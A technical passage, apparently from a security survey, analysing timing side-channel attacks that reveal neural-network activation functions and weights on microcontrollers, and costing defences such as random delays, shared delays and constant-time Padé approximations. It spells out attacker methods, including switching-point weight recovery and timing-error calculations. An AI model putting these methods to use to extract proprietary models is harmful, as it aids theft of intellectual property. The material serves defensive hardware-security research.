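Take a layer of 4096 neurons, the width of VGG-19's last hidden layer. With the random delay, ReLU and sigmoid differ by 0.41 ms per neuron on average, so the layer's total time differs by

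4096 × 0.41 ms ≈ 1.7 s

If the standard deviation of each delay is 1 ms, as the measured times suggest, the standard deviation of the total is

√4096 × 1 ms = 64 ms

The two expected totals are about 26 standard deviations apart, so the attacker could distinguish the functions by timing one inference. With the stated standard deviation of 3.16 ms, the total has a standard deviation of 202 ms, and the attacker would be wrong about once in 60,000 attempts.

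A layer of m neurons multiplies the gap by m and the spread by √m, so the separation grows from d to d√m. An attacker would get the same improvement from timing one activation m times. The next table shows the error rate from one timing of a layer when each delay has a standard deviation of 1 ms. For sigmoid and tanh, it uses the 0.069 ms gap between their undelayed averages.

| Layer width m | Total gap between ReLU and sigmoid | Standard deviation of the total | Error, ReLU or sigmoid | Error, sigmoid or tanh |
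|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 ms | 1 ms | 42% | 49% |
| 16 | 6.6 ms | 4 ms | 21% | 45% |
| 200 | 82 ms | 14 ms | 0.2% | 31% |
| 4096 | 1.7 s | 64 ms | practically zero | 1.4% |

Random dummy activations would have the same problem. If the program ran a dummy with probability one half after each of 4096 real activations, it would run 2048 dummies on average, with a standard deviation of only 32. If each dummy were a tanh taking 0.517 ms, the standard deviation of the total time would be about 17 ms, far too little to hide a gap of 1.7 s.

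### What the attacker has to know

The hardest requirement is knowing how long the multiplications and additions take. Breier and colleagues measured about 11.65 µs for a multiplication and 11.24 µs for an addition. With 4096 inputs per neuron, this arithmetic takes 94 ms per neuron and 384 s for the whole layer. The 1.7 s gap is 0.44% of the layer's arithmetic time. An attacker whose estimate of that time was off by more than about 0.22% could pick the wrong function, and repeating the measurement wouldn't help, because the error would be the same each time.

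An error of 0.22% is about a third of a clock cycle out of the 160 that one multiplication and one addition take together. The attacker would need a reference device with the same software and a closely matched clock. The input data could also interfere, since the total would shift by 1.2 s if multiplying by zero were ten cycles faster and the share of zeros among the inputs changed by five percentage points.

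An attacker with a probe might avoid this problem if the program first computes all the weighted sums in a layer and then runs the activations in a separate loop. The attacker could then time only that loop, including its delays, so the total would exclude the multiplications. The attacker would still have to know the average delay, because an error of about 3% in an average of 6.3 ms would be enough to confuse ReLU with sigmoid.

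The calculation also assumes that every neuron in the layer uses the same function and that the inputs resemble those in the reference measurements. The inputs matter little for ReLU, which is always much faster than sigmoid and tanh. But tanh takes about 0.44 ms for inputs near zero, close to sigmoid's average of 0.4485 ms. If most weighted sums in a tanh layer were near zero, its total time would be close to that of a sigmoid layer. The last column of the table is therefore optimistic for the attacker.

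In a network with several layers, the same total time may fit more than one arrangement of activation functions. Four hidden layers of equal width, each with one of three functions, allow 81 arrangements. If each function takes the same average time in every layer, these arrangements produce only 15 different expected totals, because the order of the functions doesn't affect the total. The attacker could learn that two layers use ReLU without learning which two.

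The delays must also be independent. If every pair of delays has a correlation ρ, the cross products in the variance no longer average zero, and

variance of the total = mσ² × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

A correlation of just 0.01 between the delays would raise the standard deviation of the total delay for 4096 neurons from 64 ms to about 415 ms. The attacker's error rate for ReLU and sigmoid would then be about 2% from one inference. A weak random number generator could produce such a correlation by accident, and a designer could deliberately introduce a much stronger one.

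### Sharing the delay across a layer

With Floating Mean, all the neurons in a layer would share a base delay in each inference, which need not increase the average delay. If that base has a standard deviation of 1 ms, the total for 4096 neurons has a standard deviation of at least 4.1 s, compared with a gap of 1.7 s. The gap and the spread both grow in proportion to the layer width, so a wider layer no longer helps the attacker. An attacker using one inference would be wrong 42% of the time, as with a single activation, and would need about 130 inferences to reduce the error rate to 1%.

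A designer couldn't copy the published algorithm unchanged. In Coron and Kizhvatov's full version, the program reverses the base value halfway through the run, so that a run with short delays in the first half has long ones in the second. Without the reversal, an attacker could pick out the shortest runs, which contain the shortest delays. For a neural network, the reversal would cancel most of the variation in the total time, which the designer wants to keep.

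The distribution of the base also matters more than that of independent delays. A sum of thousands of independent delays is bell-shaped, but a shared uniform base gives the total a sharp lower edge. With a standard deviation of 1 ms, the base ranges from 0 to 3.46 ms. If the individual parts of the delays are small, about 12% of ReLU inferences would then finish faster than any sigmoid inference could. An attacker watching for these would need about 37 inferences for a 99% chance of seeing one, instead of the 130 needed for averaging.

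Like a single delay, the base needs to vary in fine steps. If it were always a whole number of milliseconds, an attacker who knew the other running times could still identify the function by dividing the layer's total time by m.

Sharing also creates a weakness against an attacker who can time individual activations. The attacker can compare two layers that have the same base in the same inference, because the base cancels out. A new base for each layer would prevent this comparison, but the neurons within a layer would still share theirs. If each neuron's individual part of the delay were small, the fast and slow clusters of tanh would show up as differences between neurons, while a ReLU layer would show almost none. The designer therefore has to make both the base and the individual part vary widely. Coron and Kizhvatov describe the same trade-off between variation within a run and variation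 in the total delay.

Nobody appears to have tested shared delays on a neural network. In *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks*, Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues (2021) tested hiding across whole layers, but they did so by randomising the order in which a circuit computed the neurons. Their circuit already ran in constant time, and they shuffled the neurons to protect the weights against power analysis.

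## Dummy arithmetic that equalises running time

Random delays don't remove the average difference in running time between two activation functions, so an attacker can still find it by averaging many measurements. Dummy operations can remove the difference by making every activation function take exactly the same time for every input. All the timings are then identical, and an attacker learns nothing by collecting more of them.

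The simplest way to equalise running time is to let each function finish and then wait until a fixed time has passed, which must be long enough for the slowest case. In the unprotected measurements by Tyvodar and colleagues, one GELU took 503 cycles, so every activation would have to take at least that long. Their 2026 method takes 108 cycles because it replaces the slow library routines with short calculations that always have the same number of steps.

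### Choosing a value without branching

A program that avoids branches still has to choose between values, such as z and 0 in ReLU. Maji, Banerjee and Chandrakasan (2021), in *Leaky Nets*, did this with a mask, a row of bits that are either all ones or all zeros. For an 8-bit number z, their formula is

ReLU(z) = NOT(z >> 7) AND z

Shifting z right by seven places fills the whole number with copies of its leftmost bit, which is 1 for negative numbers. NOT flips every bit, and AND keeps a bit of z only where the mask has a 1.

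| Step | z = −123 | z = 123 |
|---|---|---|
| z in binary | 10000101 | 01111011 |
| after the shift | 11111111 | 00000000 |
| after NOT | 00000000 | 11111111 |
| after AND with z | 00000000 (0) | 01111011 (123) |

The processor executes the same three instructions in both cases. A program can choose between any two values a and b by computing (a AND mask) OR (b AND NOT mask), a standard pattern in cryptographic software.

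Maji and colleagues wanted to stop an attack they had devised, which recovers weights from ReLU's running time. The attacker sets all of a neuron's inputs to zero except one, x, so the weighted sum is wx + b, and raises x from 0 to 255. ReLU's running time changes when the sum changes sign. In one of their examples, where the bias is 108, this happens at x = 36 for a weight of −3 and at x = 16, the first whole number above 108/7, for a weight of −7. Only one size of bias fits all the switching points in this example, and the attacker can use it to calculate the weights. For weights with the same sign as the bias, the attacker first uses another input to give the sum the opposite sign.

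This is the microcontroller version of the switching-point attack that Spielman and colleagues used on server programs. When a two-layer network for MNIST digits used fixed-point numbers (whole numbers with an agreed scale), the attack recovered all the parameters exactly. With floating-point numbers, where the attacker also timed the multiplications, the errors were below 1%.

### What the 2021 defences cost

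Masking ReLU doesn't help if the multiplications leak. The three chips in the 2021 study have no floating-point hardware, so they multiply floating-point numbers with a software library routine whose running time depends on the numbers' digits. Maji and colleagues therefore gave all the weights in a layer the same exponent. Weights of 1.75, −1.32 × 2⁻¹ and 1 × 2⁻² become 1.75, −0.66 and 0.25, which the program can store and multiply as fixed-point numbers. Each weight takes three bytes instead of four, but weights much smaller than the largest one lose some precision.

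The table shows cycle counts before and after these changes. The multiplication counts before the change are averages.

| Operation | ATmega328P | Cortex-M0+ | RISC-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| One floating-point multiplication | 148 → 300 | 201 → 59 | 147 → 8 |
| 25 multiplications with additions | 6828 → 8541 | 8406 → 2258 | 7530 → 209 |
| Floating-point ReLU | 56–68 → 36 | 87–90 → 10 | 56–77 → 6 |
| Fixed-point ReLU | 7–10 → 19 | 1–2 → 9 | 2–3 → 6 |

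On the two 32-bit chips, the protected multiplications and additions run several times faster than the originals, because both chips can multiply 32-bit integers in one cycle. On the 8-bit ATmega328P, a multiplication takes twice as long, but 25 multiplications with their additions take only 25% longer because the additions become simpler. Only the fixed-point ReLU is slower on all three chips, because the original was already short.

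These defences hide the input but not the activation type. A ReLU that always takes 36 cycles on the ATmega328P is still far faster than a sigmoid, so hiding the type requires making both functions take the same time.

### One fraction for four functions

Tyvodar and colleagues gave their functions a common duration by building most of them from the same calculation. Sigmoid, Swish and GELU can all be written in terms of tanh, so the program needs only one fast way to compute tanh. They used a Padé approximant, a fraction of two polynomials that agrees with the original function to as many terms of its power series as possible. Their published cut-offs and errors match this standard one:

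R(x) = x(135135 + 17325x² + 378x⁴ + x⁶) / (135135 + 62370x² + 3150x⁴ + 28x⁶)

A program can compute R(x) with seven multiplications, six additions and one division, whatever the value of x. For x = 2, the calculation is

numerator = 2 × (135135 + 69300 + 6048 + 64) = 421,094

denominator = 135135 + 249,480 + 50,400 + 1792 = 436,807

R(2) = 421,094 / 436,807 = 0.96402759

The true value of tanh(2) is 0.96402758.

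The fraction R(x) stops approximating tanh for large inputs. Tanh never exceeds 1, but R(x) passes 1 at about x = 4.97 and reaches almost 18 at x = 500. The program therefore saturates, outputting 1 above 4.97 and −1 below −4.97. Tyvodar and colleagues chose the cut-off where the fraction and the saturated value are equally far from the true tanh. The two values are equal there, so the output doesn't jump.

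The program always prepares both answers, the fraction and the constant 1, and selects one with a mask. For x = 2 it keeps the fraction. For x = 6 it limits the input to 4.97, computes the fraction, discards it and outputs 1 (the true value is 0.999988). Computing the fraction is then a dummy operation, and both inputs take the same time.

The other functions use the same fraction with their own cut-offs:

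| Function | Between the cut-offs | Cut-offs | Below | Above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | R(x) | ±4.97 | −1 | 1 |
| sigmoid | ½ + ½·R(x/2) | ±9.94 | 0 | 1 |
| Swish | x·(½ + ½·R(x/2)) | ±8 | 0 | x |
| GELU | (x/2)·(1 + R(u)) | ±3.6 | 0 | x |

For GELU, u = √(2/π)·(x + 0.044715x³), from a common approximation of the function. The sigmoid cut-off is twice the tanh cut-off because sigmoid uses R(x/2). Tyvodar and colleagues set the other two cut-offs by trial.

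ReLU doesn't need the fraction, but their program computes it anyway and discards the result. A few instructions that do nothing make up the remaining difference of a few cycles. To limit what the compiler could change, they put the fraction's computation in its own function and inspected the compiled code.

### The cycle counts

Tyvodar and colleagues tested the protected functions on the same chip and with the same two sets of inputs as the unprotected ones, again timing every input five times. Every run took 88 cycles in the three-function version and 108 in the five-function version. The unprotected figures below are averages.

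| Function | Inputs | Unprotected | Protected | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | −8 to 8 | 12 | 88 | 7.3 times as long |
| sigmoid | −8 to 8 | 221 | 88 | −60% |
| tanh | −8 to 8 | 403 | 88 | −78% |
| ReLU | −500 to 500 | 9 | 108 | 12 times as long |
| sigmoid | −500 to 500 | 161 | 108 | −33% |
| tanh | −500 to 500 | 157 | 108 | −31% |
| GELU | −500 to 500 | 103 | 108 | +5% |
| Swish | −500 to 500 | 174 | 108 | −38% |

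The template attack can't tell the activation functions apart here, because all the templates would have the same mean and no spread. Adding up many activations doesn't help the attacker either, since a layer of m neurons takes 108m cycles to compute its activations whichever function it uses.

The method is also much faster than the random delay that Tyvodar and colleagues broke. With that delay, an activation took 10.0 to 14.5 µs on average, depending on the function. The three-function version of the method takes 1.05 µs.

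The savings for sigmoid, tanh and Swish come from replacing the library's exponentials with the fraction, which a designer could do without equalising the times. Equalising itself adds running time, mainly to ReLU. A network that uses only ReLU takes 99 extra cycles for every activation, solely to hide which function it uses.

The common duration also depends on the slowest function in the set, so adding GELU and Swish raised it from 88 to 108 cycles for all the others. An attacker who measures 108 cycles still learns that the function is probably one of these five. If a manufacturer later added an unpadded leaky ReLU to one layer, the attacker could distinguish that layer by its running time.

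### How accurate the fraction is

Tyvodar and colleagues compared the approximations with the standard functions on the same inputs. The largest errors are at or near the cut-offs, so a grid of whole numbers can miss them. The last column, calculated from the formulas and not in the paper, gives the error right at the cut-off.

| Function | Largest error, −8 to 8 in steps of 0.01 | Largest error, −500 to 500 in steps of 1 | Error at the cut-off (calculated) |
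|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 0.000096 | 0.000091 | 0.000096 |
| sigmoid | 0.0000075 | 0.000045 | 0.000048 |
| GELU | not tested | 0.00042 | 0.00057 |
| Swish | not tested | 0.0011 | 0.0027 |

The worst error for Swish is more than twice the published figure. The error is largest just above 8, where the program switches to saturation, and testing only whole numbers would miss this peak because the first one beyond the cut-off is 9. Moving the cut-off to 9.94, as for sigmoid, would reduce the worst error to about 0.0005 and shouldn't add any cycles, because only a constant changes.

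Most of GELU's published error comes from the shortcut formula. At x = 3, the formula is off by 0.00041 even with an exact tanh, and the fraction adds only about 0.000004.

Errors this small probably don't matter much. Many networks on small devices store numbers in 8 bits, which gives steps of about 0.008 between −1 and 1, about 80 times the largest tanh error. But Tyvodar and colleagues didn't run a trained network with these functions, so nobody has measured the effect on accuracy. A designer could measure it on an ordinary computer by swapping in the approximations and rerunning the test data.

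### Compilers and chips

The timing guarantee applies to the compiled program on one type of chip. Tyvodar and colleagues caution that the cycle counts, and whether the timing is constant, may depend on the processor, the compiler and its settings.

Compilers can recognise a mask calculation and turn it back into a branch. In *Breaking Bad*, Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024) ran 44,604 tests on compiled code from eight cryptographic libraries whose developers try to avoid timing leaks. They found that compilers had introduced branches or memory accesses that depended on secret data, and this happened on all six processor architectures and at every optimisation level. The developers of one affected library had formally proven its source code free of such leaks.

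The choice of compiler also affects whether the compiled code contains branches. In tests for *Binsec/Rel* (2022), a tool that checks compiled programs, optimisation by the GCC compiler tended to remove branches. The Clang compiler has a step that turns branch-free instructions into branches on Intel-type processors when it estimates that this will be faster. Tyvodar and colleagues used GCC. A manufacturer who switches or updates compilers should inspect and time the functions again.

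Even identical instructions can take different amounts of time on some processors. *MammothDP* (2026), a study of private machine learning on protected hardware, gives the example of an Intel Core i7, on which a multiplication normally takes 4 cycles but can take more than 200 if one of the numbers is extremely close to zero. The test inputs for the 2026 functions include nothing between 0 and 0.01, so they would miss such a slowdown on another chip.

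The method may not work on a processor without floating-point hardware. On the Cortex-M0+ that Maji and colleagues tested, a floating-point multiplication takes 201 cycles on average, and the time varies with the numbers being multiplied. The seven multiplications in R(x) alone would take about 1400 cycles and would make the running time depend on the input again. A designer would first have to rewrite the fraction in fixed-point arithmetic.

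A lookup table is simpler when a network stores its activations in 8 bits. Each activation function then has only 256 possible inputs, so the program could use the same code for every function and change only the table's contents. On a chip without a data cache, each lookup should take about the same time. None of these studies tested this approach, and a designer would still have to check for delays from flash memory.

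### Inside a whole network

Tyvodar and colleagues timed each activation function by itself. In a network, the processor runs the function right after a long series of multiplications, and may need a few extra cycles to fetch the function's code from flash memory. If this delay were longer for one function than for another, their running times would no longer match exactly.

A timing mismatch would be easier to exploit here than with random delays, because no randomness would hide it. If tanh took one cycle longer than ReLU in a layer of 200 neurons, the layer would take 200 cycles longer, or 2.4 µs at 84 MHz. An attacker who can isolate the activations in a recording could measure that difference in one inference.

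The running time of the next layer can also reveal the activation function. ReLU turns every negative sum into exactly zero, while an unsaturated sigmoid never outputs zero. Some programs save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, and Maji and colleagues used the resulting time differences to recover recognisable outlines of the handwritten digits given to a network as input. In such a program, the layer after a ReLU would finish early even if the designer had fully equalised the running time of the ReLU itself.

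### Power consumption

Constant timing doesn't imply constant power consumption. Maji and colleagues tested their masked ReLU by comparing power recordings for positive and negative inputs. The t-statistic for the difference passed 4.5 after about 25 measurements. The mask is the likely cause, since it is all ones for a positive input and all zeros for a negative one, and the chip's power consumption varies with the number of ones. Maji and colleagues also recovered the sign and size of a weight from power recordings of their constant-time multiplication.

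The 2026 functions select their outputs with the same kind of mask, so they may well leak in the same way. An attacker with a probe might see whether a sum lies beyond a cut-off or, for ReLU, whether it is negative. Tyvodar and colleagues did not study power consumption or electromagnetic signals in the same depth as timing, and they describe their functions as one building block of a protected network. The dummy fraction should make a ReLU look more like a tanh in a recording than idle padding would, but they did not test how well this works.

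## How the cost changes with layer width

A random delay or dummy operation adds the same time to a neuron with ten inputs as to one with thousands, so its relative overhead falls as the number of inputs grows. This is why Breier and colleagues could claim an overhead of only 2.8% to 11% for VGG-19, even though their delay made an average ReLU about 300 times slower.

### Where 2.8% to 11% comes from

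Breier and colleagues started from the arithmetic of one VGG-19 output neuron, using their times for a multiplication and an addition:

4096 × (11.65 + 11.24) µs ≈ 94 ms

They rounded this to 0.09 s, added the time for one activation with and without the delay, and compared the totals. These pairings reproduce their percentages:

| Published cost | Neuron with delay | Neuron without delay |
|---|---|---|
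| 11% | 0.1 s (slowest sigmoid) | 0.09002 s (ReLU) |
| 2.8% | 0.09311 s (fastest sigmoid) | 0.0906 s (slowest tanh) |
| 2.6% | 0.093 s (the same, rounded) | 0.0906 s (slowest tanh) |

The abstract gives 2.8% and the body of the paper 2.6%, a difference probably due only to rounding. Both ends of the range compare different activation functions. The 11% is the increase in time from a ReLU to a sigmoid that happened to get a very long delay, and the 2.8% is the increase from a slow tanh to a sigmoid that got a short one. The fastest delayed time was a ReLU's, at 2.69 ms, and using it would have lowered the bottom of the range to 2.3%.

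The delay added an average of about 6.3 ms to each function, which is 6.7% of the neuron's 94 ms. If the delay has a standard deviation of 1 ms, the overhead for the whole output layer would stay between 6.6% and 6.8% in nearly every run.

VGG-19's output layer is also an odd example. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014), which introduced the network, specifies ReLU for the hidden layers and softmax for the final layer, and the 2023 defence doesn't cover softmax. The estimate still works for the last hidden layer, which uses ReLU and has 4096 inputs per neuron.

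All of this is calculated from the times of single operations. Breier and colleagues didn't run VGG-19, and their chip couldn't have stored it. The network has about 144 million parameters, which take up 576 MB as 32-bit numbers. The plug-in board for their set-up, NewAE's STM32F3 target for the CW308, has 40 KB of SRAM and 256 KB of flash, which is less than a two-thousandth of the space needed. A single neuron with 4096 weights needs only 16 KB, so they could have timed one directly, but they don't report doing so.

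### A formula for the overhead

The same calculation works for any fan-in n:

relative overhead = mean delay / (n × time per multiply-add + activation time)

A multiply-add, one multiplication and one addition, takes 22.89 µs on the 2023 chip. The next table uses a mean delay of 6.3 ms and an undelayed ReLU.

| Fan-in n | Arithmetic per neuron | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.5 ms | 420% |
| 256 | 5.9 ms | 107% |
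| 1000 | 22.9 ms | 27% |
| 4096 | 93.8 ms | 6.7% |
| 25,088 | 574 ms | 1.1% |

Above a fan-in of a few hundred, the activation time has little effect on the overhead, which is roughly inversely proportional to n. For tanh, which takes half a millisecond without the delay, the overhead at n = 64 is 318% instead of 420%, but at n = 4096 the overheads of the two functions differ by less than 0.1 percentage points.

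Measurements of real programs roughly support the linear term. *MicroNets* (2020) found that the running time of whole networks on two microcontrollers grew in proportion to the number of operations. Individual layers varied more. Increasing one convolutional layer's input and output channels from 138 to 140 cut its running time from 37.5 ms to 21.5 ms, because the software library is much faster when these numbers are divisible by four. A small change in a layer's shape can therefore make the same delay about 1.7 times as large relative to the layer's running time.

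The bottom rows of the table describe layers that would barely fit on the test chip, if at all. With 32-bit weights, a layer with 256 inputs and 256 neurons fills all 256 KB of flash memory and leaves no room for the program. The delay would double that layer's running time. A layer with 4096 inputs could have at most 16 neurons.

The digit-reading network that Batina and colleagues reconstructed is closer to what such chips run. It has 784 input pixels, four hidden layers of 200 neurons and ten outputs, so it needs 278,800 multiply-adds, which would take 6.4 s at the 2023 speeds. Delaying its 800 hidden activations would add 5 s, an overhead of 79%. Even this network would not fit in the chip's flash memory at one byte per weight, so the similar network that Breier and colleagues timed was presumably smaller, and its overhead may well have been higher.

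### Fan-in and layer width

The 2023 abstract attributes the overhead to the number of neurons in the fully-connected layer. A layer with m neurons needs m delays, so a wider layer has more total delay. But its m outputs are also the inputs of the next layer, so a wider layer also increases the arithmetic per neuron there, which makes each of the next layer's delays smaller relative to the computation.

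The percentage overhead for one layer does not depend on its width, because the total delay and the arithmetic both grow in proportion to the number of neurons. With 4096 inputs, the overhead is 6.7% whether the layer has 10 neurons or 4096, although the total delay grows from 63 ms to about 26 s. The overhead does depend on the number of inputs. If a layer of 4096 neurons had only 64 inputs, the delays would still take about 26 s, but the arithmetic would take only 6 s.

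In a stack of layers with the same width w, the number of delays grows with w and the number of multiply-adds with w². Doubling the width therefore halves the relative overhead, although it doubles the total time spent waiting. The total may matter more for a device that has to answer within a fixed time.

The difference between fan-in and the number of activations is clearest in convolutional layers. Each neuron takes input from only a small patch of the image, and the layer applies the same weights at every position. In VGG-19's first layer, each patch is 3 × 3 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the fan-in is 27. The layer has 64 sets of weights and applies each at 224 × 224 positions, which produces 3.2 million activations. The table shows the formula's results for several VGG-19 layers, as if the 2023 chip could run them.

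| Layer | Fan-in | Activations | Total delay | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 27 | 3.2 million | 5.6 hours | 990% |
| Second convolutional | 576 | 3.2 million | 5.6 hours | 48% |
| Convolutional, 512 channels in and out, 28 × 28 positions | 4608 | 401,000 | 42 minutes | 6.0% |
| First fully-connected | 25,088 | 4096 | 26 seconds | 1.1% |
| Second fully-connected | 4096 | 4096 | 26 seconds | 6.7% |

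Among convolutional layers, protection adds a large overhead mainly in the early ones, which have a small fan-in and a huge number of activations. Convolutional layers with 512 input channels have a slightly higher fan-in than the second fully-connected layer, so their overhead is slightly lower.

VGG-19 has about 14.9 million hidden-layer activations and 19.6 billion multiply-adds in total. The delays would add 26 hours to an inference that already takes 5.2 days, an overhead of about 21%. That is nearly twice the top of the published range of 2.8% to 11%, which is for one neuron in a favourable layer.

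### Faster arithmetic makes the delay more expensive

One multiplication took 11.65 µs, which is about 82 clock cycles at 7 MHz, and an addition took another 79. The product page for STMicroelectronics' *STM32F303RC*, the type of chip on the test board, lists single-cycle multiplication, so nearly all of the multiplication's 82 cycles went on something else.

With compiler optimisation off, the program probably spent many cycles moving numbers to and from memory. Breier and colleagues may also have used double-precision numbers, which the chip would have to multiply in software. If they timed single operations with the same trigger signal as the activations, switching the trigger could also account for some cycles. The near-equal times for multiplication and addition would fit a large shared overhead of this kind.

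Breier and colleagues argue that their estimate is, if anything, too high, because it leaves out memory operations. If those doubled the time per multiply-add, the overhead at n = 4096 would fall from 6.7% to 3.4%. Optimised code raises the overhead by much more than memory operations lower it.

*FANN-on-MCU* (2019) describes a toolkit for running small networks on microcontrollers. It reports that each pass of the innermost loop on a Cortex-M4 takes 8 cycles with floating-point numbers and 7 with fixed-point numbers. If each pass does one multiply-add, this is about 20 times faster than the 2023 code.

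Networks with 8-bit numbers run faster still. Liu and Paaßen (2026), in *16-bit Precision of Convolutional Neural Networks on Microcontroller Units for 8-bit Costs*, measured 304,884 cycles on a Cortex-M4 for a convolutional layer with 32 input channels, 32 output channels and a filter five steps long, applied at 30 time steps. The layer performs 153,600 multiply-adds, so each took about 2 cycles. The processor could in principle do better, since *Neural Network Quantization for Microcontrollers* (2025) describes a standard library that performs two 16-bit multiply-adds per cycle. The processor spends most of the time loading and rearranging the numbers. In Liu and Paaßen's example of four 8-bit multiply-adds, only two of the twelve instructions multiply.

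Fully-connected layers may be somewhat slower than this because they use each weight only once. *Power-Performance Characterization of TinyML Systems* (2026) notes that they need more memory accesses than convolutional layers for the same number of multiply-adds, although convolutional layers have other overheads that can outweigh this. In *CMSIS-NN*, Lai, Suda and Chandra (2018) timed a fully-connected layer with 1024 inputs and 10 neurons at 0.1 ms on a faster processor, a 216 MHz Cortex-M7. That is also about 2 cycles per multiply-add, though the rounded time allows anything from 1 to 3.

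The next table covers optimised arithmetic with each of two countermeasures. The 2026 random delay averages about 825 cycles, and the 88-cycle fixed-time code adds 76 cycles to a ReLU.

| Fan-in n | Random delay, 8-bit (2 cycles) | Fixed time, 8-bit | Random delay, floating point (8 cycles) | Fixed time, floating point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 590% | 54% | 157% | 15% |
| 256 | 157% | 15% | 40% | 3.7% |
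| 1000 | 41% | 3.8% | 10% | 0.9% |
| 4096 | 10% | 0.9% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| 25,088 | 1.6% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.04% |

The random delay adds about eleven times as much overhead as fixed-time code at every fan-in. The 108-cycle version adds 99 cycles to ReLU, so its overheads are about 30% higher than the fixed-time figures in the table. Its overhead is still only 1.2% at n = 4096 with 8-bit arithmetic.

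A tanh layer would speed up instead, because the 88-cycle version saves 315 cycles per neuron. With floating-point arithmetic, the layer would run 34% faster with 64 inputs and 13% faster with 256 inputs.

Tyvodar and colleagues didn't measure a whole network, so these overheads are also calculated. For Liu and Paaßen's 32-channel layer, the measured cycle count can replace the formula's arithmetic term. The layer computes 960 outputs, each with a fan-in of 160. Adding 825 cycles to each output would increase the layer's running time by 260%, close to the formula's 248%. Adding 76 cycles to each would increase it by 24%.

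The formula is less accurate for neurons with very few inputs. Liu and Paaßen's layer with 14 inputs per output took 86 cycles per output, not the 28 expected at 2 cycles per multiply-add. The timings of three of their layers, with different numbers of inputs per output, fit about 70 fixed cycles per output plus 1.5 cycles per multiply-add. The fixed part presumably includes starting the loop and converting the result back to 8 bits. With these numbers, the delay's overhead would be about 450% instead of 590% at n = 64, and 13% instead of 10% at n = 4096.

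### Why optimisation doesn't help both sides equally

Optimised software also has faster activation functions, so it needs less randomness to hide them, but its arithmetic speeds up more. The gap between an average ReLU and an average tanh was about 3500 cycles in the 2023 software and 390 in the 2026 software, a factor of nine. A multiply-add was 20 to 80 times faster in the optimised examples than in the 2023 software. For the same kind of delay and the same separation between ReLU and tanh, the relative overhead is therefore roughly two to nine times higher in optimised code.

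If a manufacturer kept the original delay of 6.3 ms at 7 MHz, about 44,000 cycles, the overhead would be much larger. At n = 4096, the delay would add about 135% to the running time with floating-point arithmetic and 540% with 8-bit arithmetic.

In some optimised programs, ReLU adds no time. Each neuron ends with an instruction that limits the result to the range its number format can hold, and Liu and Paaßen note that a variant of this instruction also replaces negative results with zero. Fixed-time code would then add the full 88 cycles. Lai and colleagues compute ReLU on 8-bit numbers in groups of four, and a separate delay for each neuron would prevent this grouping. Delaying each group instead would cut the waiting time by three-quarters, but the attacker could then measure four activations for every random number.

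Lai and colleagues also use lookup tables for sigmoid and tanh, but they designed them for speed and didn't test them for timing leaks. One version adds a second table with finer steps near zero. The program has to choose between the tables based on the input, which could make its running time depend on the input again. If the single-table version runs in constant time on a given chip, a designer may only need to make ReLU take the same amount of time.

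The relative overhead of shuffling the multiplications similarly falls as layers get wider. Puškáč and colleagues report that their more secure shuffling method takes 4% longer than the original for a layer of 100 neurons and 0.49% longer for 1000. This overhead would be in addition to any from protecting the activation function.

The extra running time also uses energy, which matters for a battery-powered sensor. Liu and Paaßen's Cortex-M4 board averaged 122 mA while running the 8-bit network and drew 86 mA in sleep mode. A delay that keeps the processor busy would therefore increase energy use by roughly the same percentage as running time. Sleeping through the delay would reduce the current by about 30%, but an attacker who records power consumption could see from the drop exactly when the delay starts and ends.

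### The price of a chosen security level

So far, the delay has been fixed and the overhead has followed from it. A designer could instead start with the number of timings an attacker should need. For an attacker who averages k timings, the relation between the delay and the error rate gives the standard deviation the delay must have:

σ = gap × √k / (2x), where Q(x) is the attacker's error rate

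With x = 3, the attacker is wrong about once in 740 attempts. To make the attacker collect a million timings to tell the 2023 ReLU from the sigmoid, the delay would need a standard deviation of

0.41 ms × 1000 / 6 ≈ 68 ms

If the designer wanted a million timings to leave the attacker with an error of 1%, σ would have to be 88 ms.

Exponentially distributed delays provide this variation with a fairly low average, because their standard deviation equals their mean. Short delays are the most common, and longer ones are steadily rarer. The table shows the overhead of exponential delays with the 2023 arithmetic. Its last column gives the number of timings needed for a 99% chance of seeing a ReLU finish too fast to be a sigmoid.

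| Timings needed by averaging | Average delay | Overhead at n = 256 | Overhead at n = 4096 | Timings needed by watching for short times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.68 ms | 12% | 0.7% | 9 |
| 10,000 | 6.8 ms | 116% | 7.3% | 85 |
| 1 million | 68 ms | 1160% | 73% | 850 |
| 100 million | 680 ms | 11,600% | 730% | 8500 |

Even with 4096 inputs per neuron, requiring a million timings would add 73% to the running time.

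Exponential delays don't provide this protection against an attacker who looks for short times. With an average delay of 68 ms, about one delayed ReLU in 180 still finishes faster than any sigmoid, so the attacker needs 850 timings instead of a million.

The designer could instead draw delays from a normal distribution with its mean 3.5 standard deviations above zero, redrawing any negative values. Both methods would then need about a million timings to recognise a ReLU. The average delay would be about 240 ms, and the overhead at n = 4096 would be 255%.

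These overheads apply to timings of single activations. An attacker who can time each neuron of a 4096-neuron layer separately would have a million timings after 245 inferences.

The same random delay increases running time by a larger percentage when the code is optimised. In the 2026 measurements, ReLU and sigmoid differed by 2.42 µs, so an exponentially distributed delay would need a mean of 0.4 ms, or about 34,000 cycles, to make an attacker who averages timings collect a million of them. At n = 4096, this delay would add about 100% to the running time with floating-point arithmetic and 410% with 8-bit arithmetic. Fixed-time code adds less than 1% in either case.

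For a ReLU with a random delay to take no longer on average than the 88-cycle code, the delay could average only 76 cycles, or 0.9 µs. A uniformly distributed delay with that average would never exceed 1.8 µs, so the delayed ReLU would always finish in less than 2 µs. A sigmoid takes 2.63 µs on average without any delay, so the attacker could usually tell the two apart from a single timing.
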